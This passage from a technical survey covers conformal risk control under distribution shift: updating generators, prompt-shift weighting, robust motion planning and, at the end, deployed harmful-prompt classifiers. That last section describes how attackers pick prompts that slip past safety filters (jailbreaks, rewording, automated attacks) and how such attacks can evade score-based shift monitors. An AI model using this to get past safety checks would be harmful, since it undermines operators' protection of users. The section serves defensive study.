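| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| 6 (new model) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

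The last two columns concern deployment. The system can't list every possible reply to rescale the capped probabilities, so it uses rejection sampling. It drafts a reply with the new model and accepts it with probability β/w, or always if w is below β. If it rejects the reply, it drafts another. A reply that quotes the leaflet has a ratio w of 6, so at β = 2 the system accepts it one time in three. The accepted replies follow the blended distribution exactly. The system can also draft with the old model and accept a reply with probability w/β, or always if w is above β. This takes fewer drafts when β is small.

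The procedure never checks whether a draft is wrong, so rejection doesn't mean that the draft is bad. Rejection only lowers the frequency of replies that the new model tends to produce. Unlike a filter that abstains, the procedure always gives the customer an answer, and the operator can change the risk level without retraining either model.

### Searching from the safe end

The violation rate in the table rises from 3% to 6% and then falls back to 3%. Conformal risk control assumes that a stricter setting never makes any case worse, but that assumption doesn't hold here. The loss of a given reply doesn't depend on β, but raising β changes how often the system writes each reply, so the average loss can rise or fall.

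Conformal policy control therefore tries values of β in increasing order, starting from the old model. For each value it reweights the old losses by the ratio between the blended and old models, and adds an allowance for the unseen case, with the largest possible loss and the largest weight. It keeps going while

(Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_max · B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

and uses the last β before the first failure.

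Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 labelled replies from the old model in exactly the proportions above, 30 of them wrong, and sets α = 5%. The estimate at β = 1/2 is 5.2%, so the search stops before that, at about β = 0.457, where quotations from the leaflet have risen from 10% of replies to only 16%. The full new model is as safe as the old one and would pass the test with an estimate of 3.6%, but the search never reaches it. A team with these figures would want to certify the new model separately.

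A search that starts from the aggressive end would accept the new model immediately in this example, but in general it may accept an aggressive setting that passes by luck. Prinster and colleagues simulated losses that rise and fall, and found that standard conformal risk control missed its targets while their search from the safe end met them.

Other ways of changing a generator's distribution have the same difficulty. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes a language model favour answers whose claims have high factuality scores, instead of deleting claims afterwards. It also calibrates its threshold without sampling from every candidate distribution, and its simplest reweighted loss is again non-monotone. The method adds an option to abstain. It tracked the desired level of factuality and gave more useful answers than deleting claims did, especially when the claims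 depended on one another.

### The guarantee and its stability condition

Searching from the safe end does not by itself guarantee the target. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample for filters, with three cases and four settings. Suppose the target is 10% and no loss exceeds 15%.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 15% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
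| Case B | 7.5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Case C | 7.5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

If case A is new and the rule calibrates on B and C, it chooses setting 1, where A has a loss of 15%. If B is new, it chooses setting 2, and if C is new, it chooses setting 3. The rule chooses the wrong setting for the new case each time, and the loss is always 15%. The choice is unstable because swapping one case for another changes the setting.

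The theorem for conformal policy control therefore includes a stability term. For losses between 0 and B,

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one case replaces another. In the pharmacy example, one more wrong reply among the 1,000 lowers the chosen β from 0.457 to 0.418, a relative change of 9%. If one replacement in ten had this effect and the others had none, ε would be 0.009 and the bound would be about 5.9% instead of 5%. With an ε of 0.1, it would be 14.5%.

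The theorem does not specify the size of ε. For their version with filters, Prinster and colleagues show how to lower the working risk level enough to compensate for the instability, and they say that an analogous correction exists for policy control. Without such a correction, the true expected loss may exceed the target α by an unknown amount.

For a filter, the bound also requires the losses to change smoothly with the filter's setting. If changing the setting by d changes the loss by at most K · d, the bound is α + Kε, with ε measured in units of the setting. The losses depend on the outside world, so the user may not know K. In policy control, smoothness follows from the cap, because raising β by 1% changes the probability of any reply by about 1% at most.

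Angelopoulos's *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, which appeared at about the same time, covers losses with an adjustable setting but not the choice of a model. Its stability condition is about removing a case, while Prinster and colleagues consider replacing one, which they say is generally a weaker requirement. Their rule is always at least as cautious as Angelopoulos's one-parameter method, and neither result is a special case of the other.

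### Three experiments

The medical experiment tests the search from the safe end on a claim filter and keeps the same model throughout. It uses GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to questions from MedLFQA, a collection of four medical question sets. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false, or 0 if no claims remain. This loss can rise as the filter gets stricter. If an answer has a false claim rated 0.9 and true ones rated 0.8 and 0.7, keeping all three gives a loss of 33%, keeping the top two gives 50% and keeping only the top one gives 100%.

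Prinster and colleagues tested 20 targets from 0.5% to 10% on 25 random splits, using 70% of the data for calibration. Their method met every target on average and kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, often many more. One alternative makes the loss monotone by replacing each answer's loss with its highest value at any stricter setting. This counts the answer above as 100% false until the filter has deleted everything. The other, Learn then Test, gives a calibration-conditional guarantee, so it has to be stricter.

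The theorem doesn't explain the good result, because the loss jumps whenever the filter deletes a claim. This means no finite K exists on a continuous scale of thresholds, and K may be very large on the grid of 200 thresholds in this experiment. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged its own claims, as in Cherian and colleagues' medical test.

In the second experiment, a model chooses the data it learns from, and the policy is its rule for choosing the next record. The researchers invented a feasibility constraint that made about half of the records infeasible, and set a 20% limit on choosing infeasible ones. The policy is more likely to choose records the model is uncertain about, which are more often infeasible. The three datasets contain 8,192 simulated positions of a robot arm, 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wings and 33,005 people from a survey of medical spending.

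The method kept violations at the target on all three datasets while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the limit. This may be partly due to the experiment's design, because infeasible records had noisier measurements. The run started with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. With ten equally weighted calibration cases, the allowance for the unseen case takes up 9 of the 20 percentage points.

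The third experiment most closely resembles improving a real generator. A language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and a synthetic function scores them by whether they contain four hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols make a sequence infeasible, much as some protein sequences can't be produced in a laboratory. The old model learned from improvements among roughly 100,000 sequences from a simpler search. The researchers then trained it over 20 rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences.

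Without a limit, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control held this share down while scores still improved, and limits above 60% gave slightly better scores than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts. Limits that high allow most sequences to be infeasible, which is reasonable when a failure only wastes computation but far too permissive when a failure is a toxic molecule.

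A fourth test, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, had a 40% limit on violations. Violations stayed below the limit, while a standard method exceeded it at all three temperatures tried. None of the four tests had a new language model answer questions with calibration on an old model's labelled answers.

### What the method requires

**Computable likelihoods.** The operator needs the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the same output. An operator with full access to a language model can compute these probabilities for text, but a company that hosts a model may not disclose them. For an agent, the probability of a whole run also includes the probabilities of the responses from websites and other tools. These are the same under both models after the same actions, so they cancel in the ratio. For many diffusion models, the probability of an output is hard to compute,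 so the operator would have to estimate the ratio. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that estimation error invalidates the guarantee in other weighted methods.

The theorem assumes exact weights, but their own implementation also uses approximations. After several rounds, it treats the old data as draws from one mixture of all earlier models, and it estimates the largest weight from a sample.

The method assumes that customers keep asking the same kinds of questions and that the correctness of a given reply hasn't changed. If official dosing advice changes, old verdicts may be wrong for both models. If the questions change, the operator has to recalibrate or accept a gap between the stated bound and the actual error rate. The new model's answers may also lead customers to ask different questions, which is harder to notice.

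The theorem assumes that the old model is safe, meaning that its true risk is at most α. If its true risk is 6% and α is 5%, the search will usually fail at the first step and return the old model, with its 6% risk. Prinster and colleagues regard the assumption as mild because the user can raise α until some existing model qualifies. But raising α weakens the bound, and the operator still needs evidence about the old model's risk, such as a certificate from independent trials. The old model's risk also has to be below α, or the search has no margin to choose a different model. Four violations in 100 calibration cases already give an adjusted estimate of 4.95% (5/101), just under the 5% target.

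The old data must cover the new model's behaviour, and the cap enforces this by suppressing replies that the old model rarely wrote. Suppose the new model gives a much better kind of answer half of the time, while the old one gave it once in 10,000 replies. At β = 2, the blend gives it about 0.04% of the time. A calibration set of 1,000 would probably contain no such answer, and so no evidence that it is safe. Suppressing it is therefore justified, but the operator gets almost none of the improvement.

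Long texts make this problem worse, because the ratio for a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the reply's ratio is about 145. At β = 10, the system accepts such a draft 7% of the time. If each token is 2% more likely, the ratio is about 20,000 and the system accepts one draft in 2,000. The method is therefore better suited to short outputs or small updates than to replacing one large language model with a very different one.

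### When the prompts change

The pharmacy can compute how its own models differ, but it doesn't know how likely a customer is to ask a given question. So if the questions change, it has to estimate the likelihood ratio from samples of old and new questions.

The ratio of a question's frequency among new questions to its frequency among old ones can be estimated without new verdicts, by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a question probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), which is 4 at p = 0.8. Small errors in p matter most for questions unlike the old ones, where p is close to 1, since the ratio is 49 at p = 0.98 and 99 at p = 0.99.

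The effect on the bound has a simple ceiling when the chain estimates the ratio on separate data. Weighting by an estimated ratio gives a valid bound for the traffic that this ratio describes. The real traffic may differ from it, so by the argument for total variation distance,

violation rate ≤ α + total variation distance between the real and the estimated traffic.

Suppose questions about children rise from 10% to 30% of all questions and nothing else changes, so their true ratio is 3. If the chain estimates a rise to only 20%, and so a ratio of 2, the violation rate can exceed α by up to 10 percentage points. Without any correction, the excess could reach 20 points. More verdicts on old replies can't remove the 10-point excess, because the error comes from the traffic estimate.

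*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that are close to the new one. This makes sense if similar prompts produce similar errors. But the exact guarantee for covariate shift no longer applies where these weights differ from the true likelihood ratio.

### Tracking a changing stream of prompts

*CoFact* applies estimated ratios to the claim filter for language models when the prompts keep changing. It receives no verdicts on new answers, so it can't adjust its threshold after errors as adaptive conformal inference does. It updates a logistic model of the ratio after every prompt. It runs several copies of this model, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, because short-lived copies react quickly to sudden changes and long-lived ones are more accurate when little changes. It then combines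 their estimates, giving more influence to copies that have recently done well, and uses the result to set the weights for the claim filter's threshold.

Its theorem bounds the gap between α and the average error rate over T prompts. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

max(T^(−2/3) · V^(2/3), T^(−1/2)) + n^(−1/2),

where V adds up how much the distribution changes from each step to the next. After a single change, V stays constant and the gap shrinks as T grows. If the distribution keeps changing by the same amount at every step, V grows in proportion to T and the first term never shrinks. The missing constants mean that a user can't compute an actual bound from this formula. The result also requires the true ratio to have the logistic form that the model assumes, and an average over T prompts can hide bad periods.

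The target in the tests was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims. In the simulated shifts, the prompts changed over 2,000 steps. The table gives the results for a gradual change, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Medical answers without a false claim | Claims kept | Biographies without a false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
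| Adaptive threshold of Cherian and colleagues | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| *CoFact* | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

*CoFact* stayed close to the target under all four patterns of change on both datasets, although seven of the eight averages were slightly below 90%. The adaptive threshold, whose guarantee for groups also assumes exchangeable data, did worst on the biographies.

The third dataset, WildChat+, contains real users' prompts in chronological order, with the first half used for calibration and the second for testing. *CoFact* fell short of the target for the first 50 steps, before it had seen enough new prompts, and came close to it after about 150, so users who arrive just after a change get the least protection. The other two methods were below the target most of the time.

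### Refusing to certify

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much certainty an operator loses when it has to estimate the ratio. The operator promises that, on new traffic, the system will answer at least a set share of questions and at most a share α of the released answers will be wrong. The minimum share prevents the system from meeting the error limit by answering almost nothing. If the data can't support both promises, the method issues no certificate.

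Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 using the true ratios and 8 using estimated ratios, with no false certifications in either case. A plug-in method that doesn't guarantee both requirements violated them by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings, and weighted conformal prediction did so in 40. Estimation error therefore leads this method to certify fewer settings, whereas in *CoFact* it can create a gap between the actual error rate and α.

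The method that uses estimated ratios assumes that prompts fall into a fixed list of groups and that only the groups' shares change. Liu and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the operator knows only that the ratio stays below some limit, no amount of data is enough in every case.

For example, suppose the old model answers half of all possible questions wrong, in a pattern that no feature reveals. New customers ask only half of these questions, so no ratio exceeds 2. They might ask exactly the questions the model gets right or exactly the ones it gets wrong. If no question ever appears twice, the verdicts on old questions and the list of new ones look the same in both situations.

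Even with a suitable model of the shift, certification requires many more labelled cases as the promised share of answers approaches the highest share the system can achieve. In the simulations, halving the gap between the two required about four times as many cases. Overall effective sample size was a poor predictor of the number of labels needed. In one family of simulations, its rank correlation with that number was only 0.026. Effective sample size calculated only from cases the filter would release had a correlation of 0.936, because a few huge weights matter little if they belong to questions the system won't answer.

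Liu and colleagues also tried to certify a question-answering system for use on news stories, using labelled questions about Wikipedia articles, but the method did not issue a certificate. They later estimated that the system could not have answered the required share of questions at any of the error rates tested, so better ratios alone would probably not have produced one.

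## Planning around moving agents whose behaviour has changed

A self-driving car has to predict where pedestrians and other vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Bounds calculated from its prediction errors in light traffic may be too small for rush hour, when people brake and change lanes more often. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a diffusion model.

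Here the diffusion model produces synthetic calibration data for the conditions the vehicle currently observes, and the bound limits the probability that its planned path leads to a collision. In the earlier applications, the bound covered the generator's own outputs. This bound can fail if the diffusion model is poor, whereas a poor text generator only makes its filter withhold more replies.

### One score for a whole run

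At every time step, a learned predictor estimates where each agent will be at each of the next several steps. The score of a run is the largest value of

(distance between predicted and actual position) / σ

over all agents, all times at which the vehicle made a prediction, and all steps it looked ahead. A high score is unsafe because it means that some agent was far from where the vehicle expected it. The constant σ sets the scale for each kind of prediction. If σ is 0.1 metres for predictions one step ahead and 0.5 metres for five steps ahead, errors of 0.15 and 0.6 metres count as 1.5 and 1.2, and the score is 1.5. The bound holds for any σ fixed in advance, but a bad choice makes it looser.

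Each run counts as one case, and split conformal prediction sets a threshold C on the scores. Each predicted position gets a circle of radius C times σ. With C = 2, the radius is 0.2 metres one step ahead and 1 metre five steps ahead. If a run's score is at most C, every agent is inside its circle at every time in that run.

With a 10% error budget, a single threshold on the largest error requires only 9 calibration runs. Calibrating each prediction separately would take far more. With two agents, a 20-step run and a ten-step look-ahead, there are 380 predictions (19 × 10 × 2). Splitting the budget equally among them leaves about 0.026% for each, which requires at least 3,799 runs.

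### Planning around the circles

The vehicle uses model predictive control. At each step, it searches for the path over the next few steps that minimises its objective while keeping a minimum distance from every point in every circle. It drives the first step of that path, then predicts and plans again. This controller considers only paths that avoid the circles, whereas the guard for robot motions checked each motion after a policy had proposed it.

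If no agent leaves its circle and the controller always finds a path, the vehicle never gets too close to anyone. The probability of a collision is therefore at most α. It will often be much lower, because an agent that leaves its circle may be moving away from the vehicle.

### Generating the calibration data

Lars Lindemann and colleagues published an earlier version of this planner in 2023, which they calibrated on real runs from one set of conditions. Other planners used adaptive conformal inference, which guarantees an average error rate over the long run. That guarantee is of little use here because driving safely after a collision doesn't undo it.

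Rahaman and colleagues summarise the conditions with an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, which they call a nuisance parameter. They train the diffusion model on runs with several values of this parameter. During operation, the vehicle measures the current value, the model generates prediction errors for that value, and the planner sets its threshold from those errors.

Generating complete trajectories would be slow, so the tested version generates the errors directly. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic runs, a planning step took less than half a second on average, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone. The paper describes this as fast enough for real-time use, with a limit of one second, but its simulated vehicle moves in steps of 0.125 seconds.

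The planner can generate as many synthetic runs as time allows, but the rank argument bounds only the chance that another synthetic run would exceed the threshold. The real run comes from a different distribution, so the planner has to add a margin for the difference.

### A threshold for every nearby distribution

Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold until the violation rate is at most α for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. These distributions form a "ball" whose radius is the stated distance. The total-variation bound instead gave the increase in violations when the threshold stays the same. For this method, the operator needs to know only how large the shift can be, whereas likelihood-ratio weighting requires knowing which cases have become more common.

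Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Robust Validation*, using distances called f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to each case's likelihood ratio w and averages the results over the calibration distribution. For example, ½(w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The worst distribution in the ball has a simple form. The most economical way to cause more violations is to make all scores above the threshold more likely by one common factor and all scores below it less likely by another. That leaves a problem with only two outcomes, whatever the distribution of the scores. For the chi-squared divergence, a threshold that covers a share β of calibration scores covers at least

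β − √(2rβ(1 − β))

of the scores from any distribution within radius r.

With a radius of r = 0.05, the coverage of an ordinary 90% threshold could fall to 80.5%. To guarantee 90% throughout the ball, the threshold has to cover 96.1% of calibration scores. If the true shift is twice as large as the operator assumed, coverage with this threshold is still at least 87.5%, so underestimating the radius weakens the guarantee gradually.

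However, a chi-squared ball of any finite radius excludes every distribution with a kind of case that never occurred during calibration, because the likelihood ratio for such a case is infinite. If no driver in the calibration data reversed out of a side street, the guarantee does not cover traffic in which some do.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) raises another objection, that a single ball does not distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them. For a vehicle, the first might be more cars on the road, and the second might be drivers behaving differently in the same situation. Protecting against both when only one has changed makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

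### Small movements and arbitrary changes

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a ball of distributions that allows new kinds of cases. The ball contains every distribution an adversary could produce from the calibration distribution by moving each score by up to ε and replacing a share ρ of the scores with any values. In traffic, ε could represent everyone driving slightly differently, and ρ the share of runs in which somebody does something unexpected.

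The robust threshold is q + ε, where q is the score at level 1 − α + ρ of the calibration distribution. An original score exceeds q with probability at most α − ρ. A changed score can exceed q + ε only if the adversary replaced it, which has probability at most ρ, or if the original score already exceeded q. A changed score therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. Aolaritei and colleagues also prove that no lower threshold works for the whole ball.

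For α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05, the planner has to use the 95th percentile instead of the 90th. With 999 calibration runs, this is the 950th smallest score instead of the 900th. If the 950th score is 2.3, the 900th is 2.0 and ε is 0.2, the threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.3 + 0.2 = 2.5. A circle with σ = 0.5 metres then has a radius of 1.25 metres instead of 1 metre.

The table shows what happens at α = 0.10 as ρ grows.

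| Share of runs that may change arbitrarily (ρ) | Level of the calibration scores | Fewest calibration runs for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.10 | 100% | no number is enough |

Once ρ reaches α, the bound is useless. The adversary can make the errors arbitrarily large in a tenth of all runs, which is the entire share the bound allows to exceed the threshold. No finite threshold covers errors of unlimited size, so the circles would cover the whole road, and generating more synthetic runs wouldn't help.

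Two special cases matter for the planner. When ε = 0, the ball contains all distributions within a total variation distance of ρ. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the formula for this case in monitors that predict whether a running system will break a formal requirement. When ρ = 0, the ball contains all distributions within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε. This distance is the smallest limit on how far any case can move that still allows one distribution to be turned into the other.

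### Choosing the size of the ball

None of these formulas estimates how large a shift the operator should expect. Cauchois and colleagues suggest looking at the variation within the calibration data. Their method searches for the group of inputs, of at least a chosen size, on which coverage is worst, then sets the threshold so that this group also has the required coverage. A car company could do this for, say, the busiest tenth of its recorded runs. To find the group, the method tries many random directions in feature space, or fits a regression to find the direction in which the scores grow fastest.

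Cauchois and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a heuristic. It assumes that future conditions will differ from the calibration data no more than parts of those data already differ from the rest.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on photographs from new camera locations in iWildCam, a wildlife dataset with 182 possible labels. Standard conformal prediction fell short of the 90% target. Several combinations of ε and ρ reached it with sets of about seven labels, but the researchers identified these combinations from the test results, which an operator would not have before deployment. They describe automated tools for estimating ε and ρ as future work.

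Even a known shift can be hard to translate into a value of ε. In their image tests, the researchers added noise of a known size to every pixel. In theory, this can move a score by at most the size of the noise multiplied by the score's maximum rate of change. That bound was very loose, so they used a factor of 2 in place of the maximum rate. This was enough to reach the target in their tests, but the theorem does not cover it.

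### Ten shifted environments

Rahaman and colleagues tested their planner in ORCA, a simulator for groups of moving agents. The vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one coming towards it in its own lane. In the original data, both obstacles stayed in their lanes. In the ten shifted environments, they moved slightly faster and drifted sideways, with more drift in each successive environment. The nuisance parameter was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short period.

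The diffusion model was trained on the five even-numbered environments. Of the other five, four lay between training environments and the first lay just outside their range. The generated errors were closest to the real ones when the parameter given to the model matched the environment.

The researchers compared four versions of the planner with a coverage target of 90%.

| Calibration data | Margin for a further shift | Collisions when the vehicle planned only once |
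|---|---|---|
| Fixed data from the original conditions | None | Frequent |
| Synthetic data for the observed conditions | None | Some |
| Synthetic data for the observed conditions | Estimated from deployment runs | Almost none |
| Synthetic data for the observed conditions | Calculated from the diffusion model's errors | Almost none |

Fixed calibration data failed first, as the theory predicts. Synthetic data for the right conditions were also insufficient because the diffusion model was imperfect. Both versions that added a margin reached the coverage target in all ten environments.

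Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was below the target, because the vehicle could react to the obstacles' movements. Coverage is therefore a stricter and better test of the circles than the number of collisions.

The experimental setup also favours the method, because the environments differ mainly in how far the obstacles drift sideways, and the nuisance parameter measures almost exactly that. In real traffic, two streets with the same density may differ in ways that no single number captures. Conditions may also change during a run, a case that Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

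### Where the radius comes from

The theorem holds if the stated radius is at least as large as the true distance between synthetic and real scores. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine this distance without prior knowledge. Both of their methods for estimating it use some real data from the deployment conditions.

But an operator with such data could calibrate on them directly, without needing a diffusion model or radius. Nine runs are enough for a 90% threshold, and 99 give a reasonably stable one. Estimating the ∞-Wasserstein distance from so few runs is harder, because that distance depends on the most extreme cases. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰), yet it can make the true distance arbitrarily large. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball is less sensitive to such omissions, since raising ρ by 0.01 would cover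 the missing behaviour.

The diffusion model is more useful in conditions for which the operator has no real runs. The planner then estimates the radius by pooling real data from the most similar conditions. For medium traffic, for example, it can combine data from light and heavy traffic. This works if drivers' behaviour changes smoothly with density. If drivers weave between lanes only at medium density, the pooled data won't include that behaviour and the radius may be too small.

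### An average distance in place of a maximum

The second method for estimating the radius uses a theoretical upper bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance between the real and generated prediction errors. The bound adds up the diffusion model's errors at predicting the noise to be removed at each step, with more weight on steps where small differences can grow. The appendix divides this bound by the smallest σ to get the radius for the scores.

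The experiments, however, use the margin for the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared distance that cases have to move, so it can be small even if some cases move a long way. A limit on it does not imply the same limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, and the appendix does not connect the two.

A simple example shows that the gap matters. Suppose every synthetic run scores 2, while real runs score 2 in 80% of cases and 3 in the other 20%. To match the real scores, a fifth of the synthetic runs have to move by 1, so the 2-Wasserstein distance is √0.2, or about 0.45, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 1. A margin of 0.45 gives a threshold of 2.45, which real runs exceed 20% of the time, twice the target rate.

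The Lévy–Prokhorov ball offers a valid repair. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most d, then by Markov's inequality the share of cases that have to move by more than ε is at most d²/ε². Setting this bound to ρ gives ε = d/√ρ. For α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05, the planner would have to take the 95th percentile and add about 4.5d. In the example, this raises the threshold to 4, which covers every real run but makes the circles much larger.

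Another gap in the appendix is that the theoretical bound concerns the error for one agent, one time and one look-ahead, while the score is the largest of hundreds of such errors. The distribution of the largest error also depends on how the errors occur together. Suppose each of two errors is large half of the time. If the model draws them independently, at least one is large in 75% of its runs. If the real errors are never large at the same time, one of them is large in every real run, so the model underestimates the score even though it matches the distribution of each error exactly.

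The theoretical limit also relies on estimates. The researchers estimate the steepest change in the network's output by taking the largest value among random pairs of points, which can miss the true maximum. They also drop a term that vanishes only as the diffusion steps become very small. The version with this margin met its target in the simulation, but the proof does not guarantee that the margin will be large enough elsewhere.

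### When there is no feasible path

The theorem also assumes that the controller finds a feasible path at every step. Without this assumption, the same argument gives

probability of a collision ≤ α + probability that the controller fails to find a path at some step.

Larger circles make the second term larger. If two obstacles drive side by side and each circle has a radius of half a lane's width, the circles already block a two-lane road. A vehicle that meets them has to brake or swerve according to some other rule, and the guarantee does not cover what happens next. An operator who increases the radius to be safe may therefore reduce the chance that an agent leaves its circle but increase the chance that the planner finds no feasible path.

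The other agents must not react to the vehicle in ways that change the distribution of their movements. Real drivers do react, and if larger circles make the vehicle hesitate, they may cut in front of it more often. Their movements will then no longer resemble the data used to compute the circles. Rahaman and colleagues leave such reactions to future work.

### When the controller causes the shift

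*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with agents that react to the operator's policy. Each change of policy changes how the other agents move, which breaks exchangeability. The operator needs to know the new movements to plan the new policy safely, but can't measure them before deploying it.

The method avoids this by updating the policy in rounds. In each round, the operator runs the current policy and calibrates a safety radius on the results. The operator then increases the radius by a bound on how much the next update could increase the errors, and plans the new policy with this larger radius before deploying it. This is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which assumes that the change can raise any score by at most a fixed amount. That assumption resembles the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0.

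*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a controller with an imperfect model of its own system, with no other agents involved. The controller keeps the system in a safe region and allows a margin for errors in the model. The score is the largest model error during a run. Using the score's conformal threshold as the margin changes the controller's actions, which lead to different states with different model errors.

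One of their examples shows how a safe system can become unsafe in this way. The system has to keep its position x at or above 0. In the model, x changes at a rate equal to the input u, but in reality it changes at a rate of −(1 + x)u, so a positive input lowers x instead of raising it.

For calibration, the operator starts the system at random positions x between 0 and 1 and applies a constant input of −1 for one unit of time. The position rises in every run, so every run is safe. The operator uses the 90th percentile of each run's largest model error, about 6.2, as the margin. With a typical setting, the new controller requires an input of at least 6.2 − x, which should push x away from 0 according to the model. Instead, this input pushes x below 0 within 0.14 units of time in every run. The model error in the new runs is at least 12.3, about twice the margin. The calibration runs contained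 evidence that the model had the wrong sign, but the score records only the size of the error.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much the model error can grow with each update. Suppose the current controller uses a margin of 2.0, the conformal threshold from its runs is 2.4, and raising the margin by some amount can raise the largest error by at most half that amount. A new margin of 2.4 would not be enough, because the errors could then reach 2.6. The new margin r has to satisfy

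r ≥ 2.4 + 0.5(r − 2.0),

so the smallest safe value is 2.8. If the errors could grow as fast as the margin, no larger margin would satisfy the condition, and the operator would have to improve the model or change the controller in some other way.

Conformal policy control also limits each update, but by capping a likelihood ratio. That would not work here, because the system and its controllers are deterministic. Two controllers that act differently from the same starting point never produce the same run, so the old runs have no useful likelihood ratios. Limiting the increase in the score avoids this, but it requires an upper bound on how strongly the system's path responds to a change of controller. Runs under the old controller alone can't establish that bound, so the operator has to derive it from assumptions about the system.

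## A harmful-prompt classifier that meets new attacks

Companies often put a safety classifier in front of a language model. The classifier estimates how likely each prompt is to be harmful, and the system blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Here some users cause the shift themselves to get past the filter, whereas most of the shifts discussed so far came from changes in traffic or the operator's own updates.

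### Inputs chosen to pass the filter

Suppose an operator calibrates the threshold on harmful prompts alone, and the classifier misses 5% of them. If harmful prompts change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, the miss rate may rise or fall. But an attacker who finds prompts the classifier misses and sends only those raises the miss rate to 100%. This can happen even if the calibration set contains every kind of prompt the attacker uses.

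The total-variation bound still holds here, but it gives no protection. The distance between all harmful prompts and the missed ones is 0.95, so the bound on the miss rate is 5% + 95% = 100%. A robust ball large enough to include the attacker's prompts doesn't give a useful threshold either.

Weighting the calibration cases would work only until the attacker adapts. The missed prompts have a likelihood ratio of 20 and the others a ratio of 0, and an operator who knew this could set a threshold that blocks the current attack. The attacker would then look for prompts that pass the new threshold. Because the distribution of future prompts depends on the threshold, past traffic need not resemble it, however the cases are weighted. When a new controller changes a system's own behaviour, the operator can try to limit how much each update changes the errors, but nobody can set such a limit for an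 attacker.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that social pressure in a prompt cut coverage from 90% to 74%, even though the underlying question stayed the same.

### Watching the classifier's scores

An operator that can't predict the next attack can try to detect it quickly. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs only the classifier's scores, not labels. It measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and an equal number from the start of the stream, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a limit. Leong set this limit using 50 streams without a shift.

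Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources: reworded harmful prompts, mixed-language prompts, long conversations containing a harmful request, public jailbreaks (prompts people have used to get around a model's safety rules), and automatically generated attacks. Combining the five sources with four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs. The table gives the average number of prompts between the start of the shift and the alarm.

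| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed language | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Automated attacks | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

All 800 runs ended in an alarm, but in 106 of them the monitor also raised one before the shift or on a matching stream without a shift. The averages cover the other 694. The row for long conversations means little, because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from two thirds of the texts.

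The test is easier than it looks because the stream switches from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a classifier that rated every new prompt correctly would quickly set off the alarm. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures how fast the scores change, not how fast the classifier gets worse. When Leong streamed attacks that had already fooled one classifier, that classifier's monitor usually didn't raise an alarm, because the attacks got scores similar to those of harmless prompts.

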